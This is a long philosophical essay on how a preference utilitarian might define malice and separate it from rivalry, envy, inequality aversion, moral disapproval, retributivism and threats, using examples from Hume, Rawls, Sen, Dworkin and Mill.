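The rival in the table wanted to be ahead of Ben but did not care by how much. Other rivals want to be as far ahead as they can get, and David Hume thought this was common. In *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that people judge things more by comparison than by their real worth. If you heat one hand and cool the other, the same water will feel cold to the heated hand and hot to the cooled one. We judge our own happiness in the same way, so another person's misery makes us more aware of our happiness, and his happiness makes us more aware of our misery. Hume derived both envy and malice from this. Envy is a response to something another person now enjoys, while malice is an unprovoked desire to harm him for the sake of the comparison. He added that we want a greater distance even from people who are already below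 us. A rival of this kind may well be pleased about Ben's bicycle, so the fifth outcome no longer separates her from the malicious person.

Simple algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let x be Ann's payoff and y Ben's, both in pounds. Suppose Ann values her own payoff and also values each pound of her lead over Ben at k. The value she puts on an outcome is then

x + k(x − y) = (1 + k)x − ky.

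The left-hand side describes someone who wants to be well off and to be ahead. The right-hand side describes someone who has no interest in being ahead but gives Ben's payoff a negative weight. If k = 1, the formula becomes 2x − y. Suppose Ann has 5 and Ben has 3. If Ann cares about being ahead, she values this at 5 for her payoff plus 2 for her lead, or 7. If she instead gives Ben's payoff a negative weight, she values it at twice 5 minus 3, which is also 7. If Ben loses a pound, both values rise to 8. The two descriptions assign the same value to every pair of payoffs, so we could not tell from Ann's choices between payoffs which is correct. A definition of malice that used only the order of her preferences would therefore have to count her as malicious under both descriptions or under neither.

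For example, in some auction models, a bidder with spite α = 1/4 values outcomes in proportion to 3x − y, where x is her own payoff and y is the other bidder's. A bidder who values her lead at k = 1/2 has the same preferences, so what economists have called spite could also be a keen interest in beating the other bidder.

If Ann and Ben are dividing a fixed sum T, even ordinary self-interest is indistinguishable from malice. Since y = T − x, every pound Ben loses is a pound Ann gains, and wanting him to have less is the same as wanting more for herself. Rawls discussed a real case of this. Observers have described poor peasant societies as full of envy, and one explanation is that people there believe the stock of wealth is fixed. Rawls replied that people who believed this would have good reason to think justice required equal shares, so their supposed envy might be resentment.

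Payoffs alone can still distinguish malice from rivalry in one kind of case. Suppose Ann would pay £3 to make Ben lose £2. She would end up poorer, and her lead over Ben would shrink by £1, or his lead over her would grow by £1. A strong enough wish for Ben to lose money could explain her choice, but a wish for money or a wish to be ahead could not. Dividing the formula (1 + k)x − ky by 1 + k gives x − wy, where w = k/(1 + k), which is less than 1 however large k is. A wish to be ahead therefore gives Ben's payoff less weight than Ann's own, or equal weight if she wants only the lead. This is one reason the prices people accept matter in money-burning experiments, where they can pay to destroy somebody else's money. If someone pays only when the other person loses more than she does, however, malice and a wish to be ahead remain equivalent descriptions of her preferences.

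The removal test does not help either, because no amount of what Ann wants would be enough. If she gets another £100 and Ben's payoff stays the same, her lead grows by £100. But if her formula is 2x − y, she will want Ben to lose a pound exactly as much as before.

Rivalry is often limited to a particular pursuit, which helps to separate it from malice. Hume observed that envy depends on resemblance and closeness, so a common soldier envies his sergeant or corporal more than his general, and a poet is not apt to envy a philosopher. Suppose Ben gives up gardening and takes up the cello. If Ann wanted to be the better gardener by as wide a margin as possible, she should lose interest in how he gets on. If she wanted him frustrated, she will hope that he plays badly. This test fails if Ann compares whole lives and wants hers to go better than Ben's by as much as possible, because she will then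 care about the cello too.

Hume's account of malice also raises a problem for the basic definition. His malicious person wants to harm others "in order to reap a pleasure from the comparison". Taken literally, this makes her preference instrumental, so the basic definition would not classify it as malicious. To test whether she wants only the pleasure, we can imagine offering her a report of Ben's ruin that she knows in advance is false but would come to believe. She wants only the pleasure if this would satisfy her just as well, but she wants Ben to fail if she would refuse because he would in fact be thriving. Many people who enjoy an enemy's misfortunes would surely refuse. Anyone who would accept is a harder case for the utilitarian. She wants pleasure, as most people do, and a definition based on final preferences gives no reason to discount this preference, even when she can get the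 pleasure only by hurting Ben.

### Inequality aversion and rank

The equivalence between wanting a lead and giving Ben's payoff a negative weight holds because every pound of the lead matters equally to Ann. Other attitudes to relative position leave a visible trace in her ranking. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, a paper on game theory, contrasts two ways of modelling concern for other people's payoffs. One, which he attributes to Levine, adds other people's payoffs to the agent's own with fixed weights, which can be negative. The other is inequality aversion, which for Ann and Ben we can write as

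U<sub>A</sub> = x − a·max(y − x, 0) − b·max(x − y, 0).

The term max(y − x, 0) is Ben's lead over Ann, or zero if he has none, and max(x − y, 0) is Ann's lead over Ben, defined the same way. The numbers a and b measure how much Ann minds each pound of being behind and each pound of being ahead. When Ben is ahead, the formula reduces to (1 + a)x − ay, so Ann gives his payoff a negative weight. When Ann is ahead, it reduces to (1 − b)x + by, so she gives his payoff a positive weight.

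Ann might also care only about rank, gaining a fixed amount for being ahead, whatever the margin, and losing the same amount for being behind. The table shows how much better or worse off she considers herself when Ben loses £1 and she stays at £5, with a = 1/2, b = 1/4, a lead worth k = 1/2 per pound, and a rank bonus or penalty of 2.

| What Ann cares about, besides her own payoff | Ben falls from 9 to 8 | Ben falls from 5 to 4 | Ben falls from 1 to 0 |
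|---|---|---|---|
| The size of her lead | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Ben's having less | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Equality | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rank | 0 | +2 | 0 |

If Ann is averse to inequality, she wants Ben to come down to her level but no further. If she cares about rank, Ben's losing a pound matters to her only if it brings him level with her or puts him behind her. We can distinguish both attitudes from a constant wish that Ben have less, provided that we can observe her preferences at several gaps between what she has and what he has.

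But malice does not have to be constant. On the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, a spiteful agent may want to frustrate others only "under some conditions", which could include the other person being ahead. Suppose Ann wants Ben frustrated while he is better off than she is, and is otherwise indifferent to him. Her ranking is then the same as that of an inequality-averse person with b = 0, who minds being behind but not being ahead. A non-linear ranking can therefore rule out constant malice, but not malice that depends on whether Ben is ahead.

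A similar ambiguity affects a third attitude that Hirota describes, in which an adversary values the gap between what other people could have achieved together and what they actually achieve. When the achievable amount is fixed, this adversary ranks outcomes exactly as someone who puts a negative weight on those people's total payoff would, but the rankings differ when that amount can change. The adversary would rather see Ben end up with 2 when he could have had 10 than with 2 when he could have had 3, and might therefore wait until he had more to lose. Someone who only wanted Ben to have little would be indifferent between these outcomes.

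### Envy, grudgingness and spite

Rawls's vocabulary helps classify the envious neighbour, who wants Ben to lose his new car although she would not get it. Rawls defined envy as a tendency to view other people's greater good with hostility, even though their good fortune takes nothing away from us. An envious person is willing to make both herself and the other person worse off, "if only the discrepancy between them is sufficiently reduced". He distinguished this from benign envy, as when we call a happy marriage enviable and wish the couple well, and from emulative envy, which leads us to work for something similar.

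The removal test separates emulative envy from malice, since a person who wants a car like Ben's has no reason to want Ben to lose his. It can also show that the neighbour who is envious in Rawls's full sense is not malicious. If somebody gives her an equally good car, she no longer has a reason to want Ben to lose his, because his loss was only a way to close the gap between them. Protasi's *Varieties of Envy* distinguishes emulative, inert, aggressive and spiteful envy, partly by whether the envier cares about the good or about the rival. This distinction helps, but a person who cares about the rival may still want only to be his equal.

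Some philosophers doubt that any envy is entirely benign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents their argument. If Ann is pained by the difference between her and Ben, and not just by her lack of a car, then she must see some improvement in Ben losing his. She may be a "decent envier", who would not press a button to deprive him of it even in secret, because she likes him or thinks it would be a rotten thing to do. She might sincerely deny wanting him to lose it. But her distress tends to go away if he does, which is hard to explain if she only wanted a car of her own. This is a good reason to apply the removal test, like the switch test, to Ann's separate preferences and not only to what she would choose overall. The decent envier's hidden desire may still be a desire for equality, though, and hiding it does not make it malicious.

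People who are better off have corresponding attitudes. Rawls called them jealous and grudging if they want those below them to stay there, and spiteful if they would deny others even benefits that they themselves do not need and could not use. But his spiteful person is trying to "maintain the distance" between herself and others. If Ann is spiteful in this sense, she should not object to a benefit for Ben as long as her own position rises by the same amount, whereas a malicious Ann still would. Rawls's spite is therefore wider than malice on the basic definition. Aristotle's account, which Rawls mentions in a note, is closer to malice because its spiteful person is pleased at others' bad fortune, whether or not they deserve it.

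This conflicts with Harsanyi's view that envy is a clear case for exclusion. His view has some merit, because when an envious person succeeds in making someone else worse off, nobody has more goods than before. But a rule that excluded every wish about relative position would exclude much that people reasonably care about. The Stanford entry describes an argument that excellence in a field is part of a good life and is essentially comparative, so a rival's decline can improve one's own position. Rawls also thought that some envy was excusable, because a large enough inequality can damage a person's self-respect, and that satisfying this envy would make her better off. It seems best not to classify the wish for equality or status as malicious. A utilitarian who wants to exclude such a wish can add a separate rule, and even without one, Ben's preference for keeping his car will count against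 it.

### The chess player

Suppose Ann plays chess against Ben and wants him to lose. She also wants him to want to win, because beating someone who isn't trying is not very satisfying. Together these wishes sound like malice, since she wants Ben to have a preference and wants it to be frustrated. Even the status seeker did not want this, because she would have been content for Ben to stop caring about medals and let her get ahead.

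We cannot apply the removal test directly, because Ann cannot beat Ben without his losing. Edward makes the same point against Nozick's table. A boxing match where a draw does not count as a win has only three possible outcomes, because the two boxers cannot both win. A person may have no preferences about a fourth, impossible outcome.

The switch test is more useful, provided that we hold Ben's effort fixed. Suppose he has bet that Ann will win, and so hopes to lose, but is too honest to play below his best. A merely competitive Ann would still want to win as much as before, but a malicious Ann who knew about the bet would rather lose, and might leave her queen where he could take it. The competitive player's wish to win is therefore not a wish for Ben's preference to be frustrated, whatever that preference is. Her wish for him to want to win could still be malicious.

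A common defence of Ann, the chess player, is that Ben has a wider preference for a real contest, but this doesn't show that she is free of malice. Ben would rather lose a hard game than win because Ann let him, and he would rather do either than not play. By trying to beat him, she satisfies this wider preference even if she frustrates his narrower preference for winning. This gives utilitarians a good reason to approve of chess clubs. But his wider preference would be satisfied just as well if she played her hardest because she could not stand him and wanted to see him fail.

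The defence also fails when Ben never agreed to compete. Suppose he and Ann work in sales, and their employer announces that whichever of them sells less this month will lose their job. Ben hates the idea, but he now wants very much to outsell her. Ann relishes the contest. She can't be satisfying a wider preference of Ben's for a real contest, because he wanted no contest at all. If the defence were what cleared her at the chess club, she would have to count as malicious here. Yet her attitude to Ben may be the same in both places. She wants to win, and would be glad to hear that he had found a better job the next day. Ben's consent greatly affects how much the contest harms him and whether someone has wronged him by imposing it, but it does not change what Ann wants.

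Ann may also compete with Ben without his knowing. If she resolves to publish a novel before he does, and he only wants to write a good one, she can win without frustrating any of his preferences, so her wish to win needs no defence.

For a better defence, suppose the chess club hires a coach who plays at full strength for a flat fee and does not mind who wins. If Ann enjoys beating the coach as much as beating Ben, then she wanted resistance from Ben, and she wanted him to want to win only because people who don't want to win rarely try. Her preference that he want to win is instrumental, and her preference for his defeat is constitutive, so she has no final preference for his frustration. We can describe the victory she wants as checkmate against the opponent's best play. A preference for that is base-level, because its content does not mention the satisfaction or frustration of anyone's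 preferences.

Without this last condition, it would be too easy to excuse malice as a kind of sport. A torturer could claim that he was playing a game which he would win when Ben had lost everything he cared about, and that Ben's losses were merely part of winning. But he cannot describe this victory without referring to the frustration of Ben's preferences, so his wish to win is itself a frustration preference. If he instead defined winning as a specific event, such as the burning of Ben's house, we could use the switch test to ask whether he would still want it if Ben wanted the house gone. The defence that a loss is part of winning also covers only the losses that winning itself involves. If Ben is checkmated and then misses the last bus home, his long walk is not part of Ann's victory, so her wish to win gives her no reason to be glad of it.

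Some players would find the coach a disappointing opponent, however hard he played, because they want to beat someone who minds losing. The no-desire test counts against such a player, since she would rather Ben wanted to win and failed than never cared. Her explanation may still be innocent: an opponent's desire to win shows her that the win is worth having. We can provide that evidence another way by supposing that everyone else at the club longs to beat the coach and none of them has managed it. If she is now happy to play him, she wanted a victory that people value. If she still misses Ben's disappointment, that part of her preference is malicious on the basic definition, although it may be mild and brief.

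## Separating malice from moral disapproval

Ann may object to Ben's having something she does not want herself, simply because she thinks it wrong for him to have it. The removal test is little help here, because she wants only that he go without, and nobody can give her that at no loss to him. She also gains nothing else from his loss, which in other cases would be a sign of malice. A definition that treated disapproval as malice would classify most moral reformers as malicious.

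### The prude, the lewd man and the book

Sen devised the standard example of disapproval in 1970. A prude and a lewd man differ in how they rank three possibilities for a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*: the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or no one does.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| The lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

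Both men are meddlesome, because each cares more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. The prude dislikes the book but would read it to keep it from the lewd man. The lewd man would like to read it but would give it up if the prude had to read it instead.

Sen used the case to show that individual liberty can conflict with unanimous preference. If each man decides about his own reading, then the lewd man reading the book is better than nobody reading it, and nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so whichever outcome society chooses, one of the others is better.

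These rankings can come from very different motives. In Chang's version, the lewd man would enjoy the prude's discomfort and shock, and the prude is distressed by the thought of the lewd man enjoying the book. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), the lewd man wants to corrupt the prude, who would rather read the book himself because he thinks this less dangerous. The switch test distinguishes the two lewd men. If the prude turned out to be longing for the book, the one who wanted to shock him would lose interest, while the one who wanted to corrupt him would still hand it over. Only the first might be malicious, and he is if he wants the prude to read the book solely because the prude doesn't want to.

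Which preferences a utilitarian excludes can determine who gets the book. Suppose the prude has a preference of strength 2 against reading it and a preference of strength 3 against the lewd man reading it. The lewd man has a preference of strength 2 for reading it and a malicious preference of strength 3 for the prude to read it.

| What the utilitarian counts | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |
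|---|---|---|---|
| Every preference | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only preferences about one's own reading | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every preference except the malicious one | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each method recommends a different outcome. If the utilitarian excludes only malice, the prude's disapproval still counts and nobody reads the book. The utilitarian would need a further reason to ignore his disapproval, or a definition of malice that includes it.

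The second method, Dworkin's, gives the book to the lewd man although both men would rather the prude read it. Chang accepts Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences except where everybody's overall preferences agree. He follows the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that people should be free to trade away their right to decide what they read. Sen objected that the lewd man could not make sure that the prude read the book, and that either man might refuse the trade because he believed in minding his own business. Chang answers that the first objection is only practical, and that a man who refuses the trade on principle does not prefer its outcome, all things considered, so the two men no longer agree. A utilitarian who excludes malice could make the same exception. If the prude is willing to put up with the shock to keep the book from the lewd man, he does not need protection from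 the lewd man's malice.

### Meddling

Julian Blau defined meddling in *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), a paper on Sen's result. A person is meddlesome if he opposes another person's preference in that person's private matter more strongly than he holds his own preference in his own private matter. Blau compared strengths using only the order of the options. One preference is stronger than another if its two options lie further apart in the same ranking and the other pair falls within that span. The prude ranks nobody's reading the book first, his own reading it second and the lewd man's reading it third. His opposition to the lewd man's reading it spans first to third, while his dislike of reading it himself spans only first to second, so his opposition is stronger.

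In Sen's example, the conflict arises only if both men are meddlesome. The lewd man would rather read the book himself than have nobody read it. If he also prefers the prude's reading it to his own, he ranks the prude's reading it above both, which makes him meddlesome. The same reasoning applies to the prude. If either man cared more about his own reading than about the other's, they would not both prefer that the prude read the book rather than the lewd man, and no unanimous preference would conflict with liberty.

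Blau's definition of meddlesomeness helps explain Sen's conflict, but it does not identify malice. The prude is meddlesome, yet he would still want the lewd man not to read the book even if the lewd man came to detest it, so his preference is merely opposed to the lewd man's. Someone can also be malicious without being meddlesome. If Ann wishes to thwart Ben, but that wish is weaker than her preference about what she reads herself, Blau's definition does not apply to her.

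Whether a person is meddlesome also depends on what the other person wants. If the lewd man comes to detest the book, the prude no longer opposes him and so is no longer meddlesome, although nothing about the prude has changed.

*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green 1994) uses a condition with a similar limitation. Green calls a person nonpaternalistic if she never objects to a change that does not harm her own interests and that everyone else likes at least as well as the status quo. Suppose Ben wants to read the book, Ann's interests are not at stake, and nobody else minds. If Ann objects, she violates the condition whether she disapproves of the book or wants to thwart Ben.

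The Mill in Green's title is John Stuart Mill, who discussed a more serious kind of meddling in *On Liberty* (1859). He gave the example of a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding the religious feelings of others, retorts that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill thought that a person's feeling for his own opinion and someone else's offence at his holding it are no more comparable than an owner's desire to keep his purse and a thief's desire to take it.

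Mill could say this because he thought that people have interests distinct from their preferences. As Green explains, Mill held that a person's mere preference that someone else not do something does not make the act damaging to his interests. A preference utilitarian has no separate notion of interests to appeal to. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* describes the traditional reading of Mill, on which an action is self-regarding if it does not affect other people against their wishes. If frustrating someone's wish is enough to affect him, then Ben's worship affects the bigot, and hardly any action is self-regarding. The bigot's retort follows from unrestricted preference utilitarianism, which counts his offence in the total along with Ben's devotion.

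But neither the bigot nor the thief in Mill's comparison needs to be malicious. The thief wants the money and would be just as happy to find it in the road, while the bigot wants the worship to stop and would be delighted if Ben converted. Mill's argument gives a reason to discount offence at other people's beliefs, whether or not the offended person wants anyone to be thwarted.

### If Ben had never wanted it

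The bigot's delight at a conversion suggests a way to tell disapproval from malice, the no-desire test, which compares how Ann feels about Ben wanting something and being denied it with how she feels about him never wanting it. In the book example, Ben could want to read the book and do so, want to read it and be stopped, or never want to read it and leave it alone. If Ann disapproves of the book, the last outcome gives her everything she wants. She may even like it best, because she thinks the desire itself is unwholesome. If she instead wants Ben to have a frustrated preference, she will prefer that he want to read the book and be stopped.

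She might even want Ben to desire the book more. She could then lend him an enthusiastic review of it and hide the only copy, which would make no sense for a prude.

However, some malicious people are indifferent between the last two outcomes. Suppose Ann wants only that any desires Ben has be frustrated. She is sorry when he gets something he wants, but she does not mind if he wants nothing. Her preference fits the basic definition, but the no-desire test does not detect it, because she likes his never wanting the book just as much as his wanting it and not getting it.

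The switch test does detect her preference. In the last column of the table, Ben detests the book and somebody makes him read it. The numbers are illustrative, and 0 means Ann neither welcomes nor minds the outcome.

| What Ann cares about | Ben wants it and reads it | Ben wants it and is stopped | Ben never cares about it | Ben detests it and has to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His not reading it | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
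| His not reading it and not wanting to | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| There being a frustrated preference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No preference of his being satisfied | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and fourth rows differ only in the last column. A prude who objects only to Ben reading the book also objects when he has to read it, whereas someone who wants none of Ben's preferences satisfied does not.

The no-desire test can also make an innocent preference look malicious. Suppose Ann is Ben's teacher and thinks that giving things up builds character. She would rather he long for the book and go without it than not want it at all. But she wants him to be frustrated only because she thinks it will build his character, and she would have no reason to prefer it if he already had the character she hopes for. We therefore have to apply this test, like the others, to what Ann wants for its own sake.

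A definition of malice must do more than mention frustration, as the opponent of slavery shows. Suppose Ben owns slaves, and Ann says that she wants slaveholders' preferences frustrated. If malice were simply a preference that another person's preference be frustrated, her statement would make her appear malicious. But she would much rather Ben had never wanted to own anybody, and if he came to want his slaves freed, she would be glad to see him get his way. She picks out slaveholders' preferences by what they are for, because she wants nobody to own anybody. That is a base-level preference, and the words "whatever it is" exclude it from the basic definition.

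Now suppose the government offers to free Ben's slaves and pay him their full price. An abolitionist who wants only to end slavery could accept this if the slaves lost nothing by it. Ann may still object that Ben deserves to end up worse off. Her objection is much closer to malice, because it is not about slavery itself.

### The retributivist

A retributivist believes that wrongdoers deserve punishment whether or not it does any good. Suppose Ben has robbed a stranger, and Ann, a retributivist who knows neither of them and so is not seeking personal revenge, wants him punished. The usual sentence is a year in prison, but Ben has nowhere to live and would be glad of the bed and the meals. Ann would not think that justice had been done, and would want the court to find a sentence that he minded.

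Her ranking therefore reverses when his does. Unlike the snob, who uses Ben's dislikes only to choose a coat, she wants the sentence to be unwelcome to him. She also fails the no-desire test, since she would rather he value his freedom and lose it than never care about it. She has a final preference that Ben's preference, whatever it is, be frustrated, which is malicious on the basic definition.

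Many supporters of punishment do not want the offender's preferences frustrated as an end in itself; only pure retributivists do. Suppose Ben is in prison for theft. If Ann wants prison to be unpleasant because a pleasant one would deter nobody, her preference is instrumental, and a convincing rumour that Ben was miserable would satisfy it just as well. If she wants to prevent him from stealing, she need not mind if he enjoys prison. If she wants him to understand what he did, and thinks that only hardship will teach him, she will be satisfied if he comes to understand it without hardship.

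Even she differs from a sadist. She would rather the robbery had never happened, and she wants Ben to lose no more than fits the crime. If she learned he was innocent, she would want him released, whereas someone who wanted him to suffer on any pretext would look for another charge. These differences limit when and how much she wants Ben's preferences frustrated, but within those limits she wants what a malicious person wants.

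A preference utilitarian could accept this verdict and exclude Ann's preference. She would then justify punishment by its effects on crime, as utilitarians have usually done. The reason for giving bigoted preferences no weight is also a good reason to exclude retributive ones. If retributive preferences count, enough indignant citizens can justify an extra year in prison for Ben, even if it prevents no crime. A retributivist ought to dislike this result too, because she believes the sentence should depend on what Ben did, not on how many people have heard about it.

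The drawback of accepting the verdict is that it calls a conscientious judge "malicious" even though the judge bears Ben no ill will. A theorist could avoid this by excluding "frustration preferences" and reserving "malicious" for preferences that come from ill will. But ill will is one of the grounds of a preference, so on the strict reading the definition would no longer be purely preference-based.

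Ann's preference cannot be separated from malice by saying that she wants Ben to get what he deserves. On that description, Ben's frustration is just part of his getting what he deserves, as his defeat is part of Ann's victory at chess. But Ann cannot describe what Ben deserves without mentioning his frustration, as she could describe checkmate, because any particular punishment she named would no longer satisfy her if he welcomed it. If we excuse her anyway, we have to excuse everyone who sincerely believes that the people they want to thwart deserve it. Excusing only those who are right about desert would require a standard of desert, which a preference utilitarian does not have.

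### Exempting moral grounds

Another option is to exempt any preference that a person holds on moral grounds, such as a belief about what justice requires. This would exempt the retributivist's preference whether or not frustration is part of what she wants. It would also exempt some of the preferences that a theory of malice most needs to count as malicious.

Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), imagines a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled and Jews to have fewer, "just because of who they are". The Nazi may not hate any Jew he has met, and he stands to gain nothing himself. He holds a political theory about who is entitled to what. If a definition of malice exempts preferences held on moral grounds, it therefore exempts his.

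His preference is malicious under the basic definition, provided it is final, because he wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences fulfilled, whatever those preferences are. His case also shows the weakness of the no-desire test, since his preference would be satisfied just as well if Jews wanted very little or if there were no Jews left. The basic definition can classify his preference correctly by its content alone, regardless of whether he holds it from conviction or from hatred.

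It would often be hard to tell whether a preference came from malice or moral disapproval. Dworkin makes this point about people who object to the public display of pornography. Some think it is wrong, some dislike being reminded of what their neighbours enjoy, and some are ashamed of their own interest in it. He thinks the difficulty of sorting out these motives is partly conceptual, because our vocabulary for motives is too coarse. He would allow restrictions that may rest on mixed motives only if they do no serious damage to the people they restrict. A rule like this would not help with the Nazi, because the damage he wants is serious.

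Dworkin has a different argument for excluding the Nazi's preference, which does not require a definition of malice. A utilitarian can be neutral between poetry and push-pin, a children's game, because nothing in her theory of justice favours one over the other. But her theory does hold that everyone's preferences count equally, which implies that the Nazi's theory is false and that officials should try to defeat it. If they also count his preference, they must work to fulfil it as energetically as any other. Dworkin concludes that a utilitarian who counts the Nazi's preference contradicts herself, because that preference competes with utilitarianism for the same "logical space".

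He anticipates the reply that utilitarians can count the fact that the Nazi has this preference without accepting that the Nazi's theory is true. He thinks this distinction fails, because counting the fact already denies that justice requires us to oppose the preference. He concedes that if utilitarianism were only a procedure for choosing a constitution among people with rival political theories, it could give the Nazi's preference and the utilitarian's equal weight without contradiction. But the utilitarianism he is criticising claims to be a full theory of justice.

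His critics think that even this theory can count the preference consistently. Chang points out that a utilitarian can reject the Nazi's theory, and try to talk him out of it, while still believing that she ought to count his preferences for as long as he has them. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) makes the related point that if the Nazi's theory of justice won the count, officials would enforce it only on the utilitarian ground that it satisfied the most preferences, and would have to abandon it if enough Nazis changed their minds. But the Nazi believes that Jews are entitled to less no matter how few people agree with him.

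The critics seem to be right about the logic. A person can think a preference mistaken and still think that she should help satisfy it. For example, she might buy a friend a ticket to a film she is sure is dreadful. But this may not protect the Jews in Dworkin's example, because officials who reject the Nazi theory might still have to put it into practice. Chang agrees that the position is awkward even if it is consistent. A utilitarian who counts political preferences becomes partly a "political pollster", who finds out what other people think is right when she should be working it out for herself. She may then have to sacrifice some people's personal interests to a theory she believes is false.

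In an essay on objectionable preferences that Chang quotes, Brian Barry remarks that a utilitarian would seem "rather eccentric" if he used Barry's judgment as an ingredient in his own judgment about social welfare. This suggests a better reason than contradiction for leaving moral preferences out. When Ann says that slavery is wrong, she offers a judgment for other people to accept or reject. She would be baffled if an official responded by adding 3 to the case for abolition and then added up the opinions on the other side. The same reason applies to the prude's disapproval of the book and the retributivist's belief about desert, so a utilitarian can leave all of these out of the count without calling any of them malicious.

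Dworkin made a similar point in reply to Hart. Hart had suggested that the disinterested preferences of liberals decided the matter when England repealed its laws against homosexual relationships in 1967, and asked how counting those preferences could have wronged anybody. Dworkin replied that these liberals had not offered their own numbers as an argument, and that the case for reform would have been just as strong if few or no heterosexuals had wanted it. The abolitionist can say the same about slavery, but a utilitarian will then have to rest the case on the preferences of the slaves and others with a personal stake, and hope that these outweigh the slaveholders'.

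Chang argues that excluding political and moral preferences is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because Dworkin's argument applies to every theory that competes with utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones such as Rawls's. The exclusion also threatens choices people make about their own lives out of moral conviction. Chang would count a person's wish not to encounter pornography, even if her reasons are moral, so long as it concerns her own experience and not how other people should live.

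The exclusion is too narrow because people can be partial or hostile without holding a theory of justice. Dworkin imagines a community in which many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. He thinks these preferences conflict with utilitarianism just as the Nazi's do. Chang replies that affection need not assert anything about justice, so it cannot contradict a theory of justice. If he is right, the same is true of plain malice. If Ann wants Ben thwarted because she cannot stand him, she is not claiming that he is entitled to less. Dworkin's argument would then exclude the abolitionist's preference and count Ann's, when a definition of malice should do the reverse.

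C. Edwin Baker, a legal scholar whom Chang cites, would narrow the exclusion to external preferences that deny the inherent equality or worth of persons. This would exclude the Nazi's preference and keep the abolitionist's. It might also keep the retributivist's, since she can regard Ben as her equal and hold him responsible for that very reason. But Larry Alexander, another legal scholar, points out that someone can believe heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality without believing that anyone has less worth. Baker's rule would let that preference count against gay people, although Alexander considers the preference immoral in itself.

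A preference utilitarian would also have to explain what "worth" means in terms of preferences. She could say that a preference denies somebody's equal worth if it gives his preferences less weight because of who he is rather than what he does. This describes Dworkin's Nazi well enough, but a bigot can easily restate his target as conduct by objecting to everyone who worships in a certain way. Baker's rule also does not cover private malice. Ann can believe that Ben is her equal in every respect and that the law should treat them alike, and still want him never to get anything he wants.

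## Handling retaliation, threats and other conditional preferences

Suppose Ben steals Ann's bicycle, and she now wants him to lose his. She bore him no ill will before the theft, and unlike the retributivist she has no theory about what thieves in general deserve. If she only needs to get to work, a replacement will satisfy her, so she passes the removal test. But if her insurers have bought her a better bicycle, the police have frightened Ben out of stealing again, and she still wants something of his to go wrong, she is a true retaliator. She wants Ben frustrated for its own sake, but she would not want this if he had not stolen her bicycle.

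Her preference is conditional, but that word covers several attitudes, and the basic definition does not treat them all alike.

### Where the condition goes

Suppose Ann is about to play Ben in a chess tournament and suspects that he may cheat with a hidden computer. She may already want him to lose if he cheats. The condition is then part of what she wants, and her preference is frustrated only if he cheats and doesn't lose.

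Ann's preference that the arbiter disqualify Ben for cheating need not be a wish to thwart him. Suppose Ben hopes to be disqualified so that he can catch an early train. If Ann still wants him disqualified because she cares about the rules, her original preference was merely opposed to his. If she would now rather the arbiter made him play on, she wants Ben's preferences frustrated if he cheats, whatever they are. Read strictly, the basic definition does not cover even this preference, because she wants them frustrated only if he cheats. We can cover it by adding the words "at least under some conditions", as *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) does in its definition of spite.

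Alternatively, Ann may have no such wish before the game, but have a temper that will make her want Ben thwarted if he cheats. Here his cheating triggers a new preference and is not part of its content. On the basic definition, she has no malicious preference today, but will have one if he cheats. The difference affects what she has reason to do beforehand. She has a reason to ask for a vigilant arbiter if she already wants a cheating Ben to lose, but not if she merely knows that cheating would make her vindictive. In that case, she might prefer to withdraw from the tournament to avoid losing her temper.

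Finally, Ann may plan to frustrate Ben without wanting his frustration for its own sake. Suppose she is the arbiter and will disqualify Ben if he cheats, because that is her job. She does not want him to lose, and would be relieved if somebody else had to deal with it. The basic definition requires a final preference for Ben's frustration, so it does not apply to her.

| | Ben plays fairly | Ben cheats and gets away with it | Ben cheats and comes to grief |
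|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wants him thwarted if he cheats | satisfied | frustrated | satisfied |
| His cheating would make her want him thwarted | no preference | frustrated | satisfied |
| She only plans to disqualify him | no preference | no preference | no preference |

The first column creates an odd problem for a utilitarian who adds up satisfied preferences. Suppose a thousand spectators want Ben thwarted if he cheats. He then satisfies a thousand preferences by playing fairly, even though it makes no difference to any of the spectators. The utilitarian could avoid this by treating a conditional preference as void when its condition isn't met, like a bet on a race that never takes place.

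### Threats

Suppose Ann rents a cottage to Ben and tells him she will sue if he damages it, even though a lawsuit would cost her more than she could recover. She likes it best if he does no damage, next best if he does some and she doesn't sue, and least if he does some and she sues. She wants Ben to expect a lawsuit only because this will make him careful, and she wouldn't threaten him if he were careful anyway. Her preference that he expect a lawsuit is instrumental, so it is not malicious.

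It isn't enough, though, that she would prefer never to carry out the threat. The retaliator would also rather Ben had never stolen her bicycle. To tell the two apart, we have to suppose that the threat has failed. Ben has wrecked the kitchen and moved abroad, Ann is selling the cottage, and nobody else knows what she said to him. If she wanted only to deter him, she has no reason left to sue. If she still wants to, and not for the money, she wants something other than deterrence. (With more tenants to come, she might sue to protect her reputation, which would again be instrumental.)

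A threat can also be a pretext. Ann might threaten to sue Ben if he leaves a footprint on the carpet, knowing that the lane outside is always muddy, and be disappointed when he leaves none. She wanted him to break the rule so that she could sue him.

An honest threat, however, will not deter Ben if he knows how Ann ranks the outcomes, because he can work out that she will not sue. It would be more effective if she really wanted to punish him.

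### Wanting retaliation because wanting it deters

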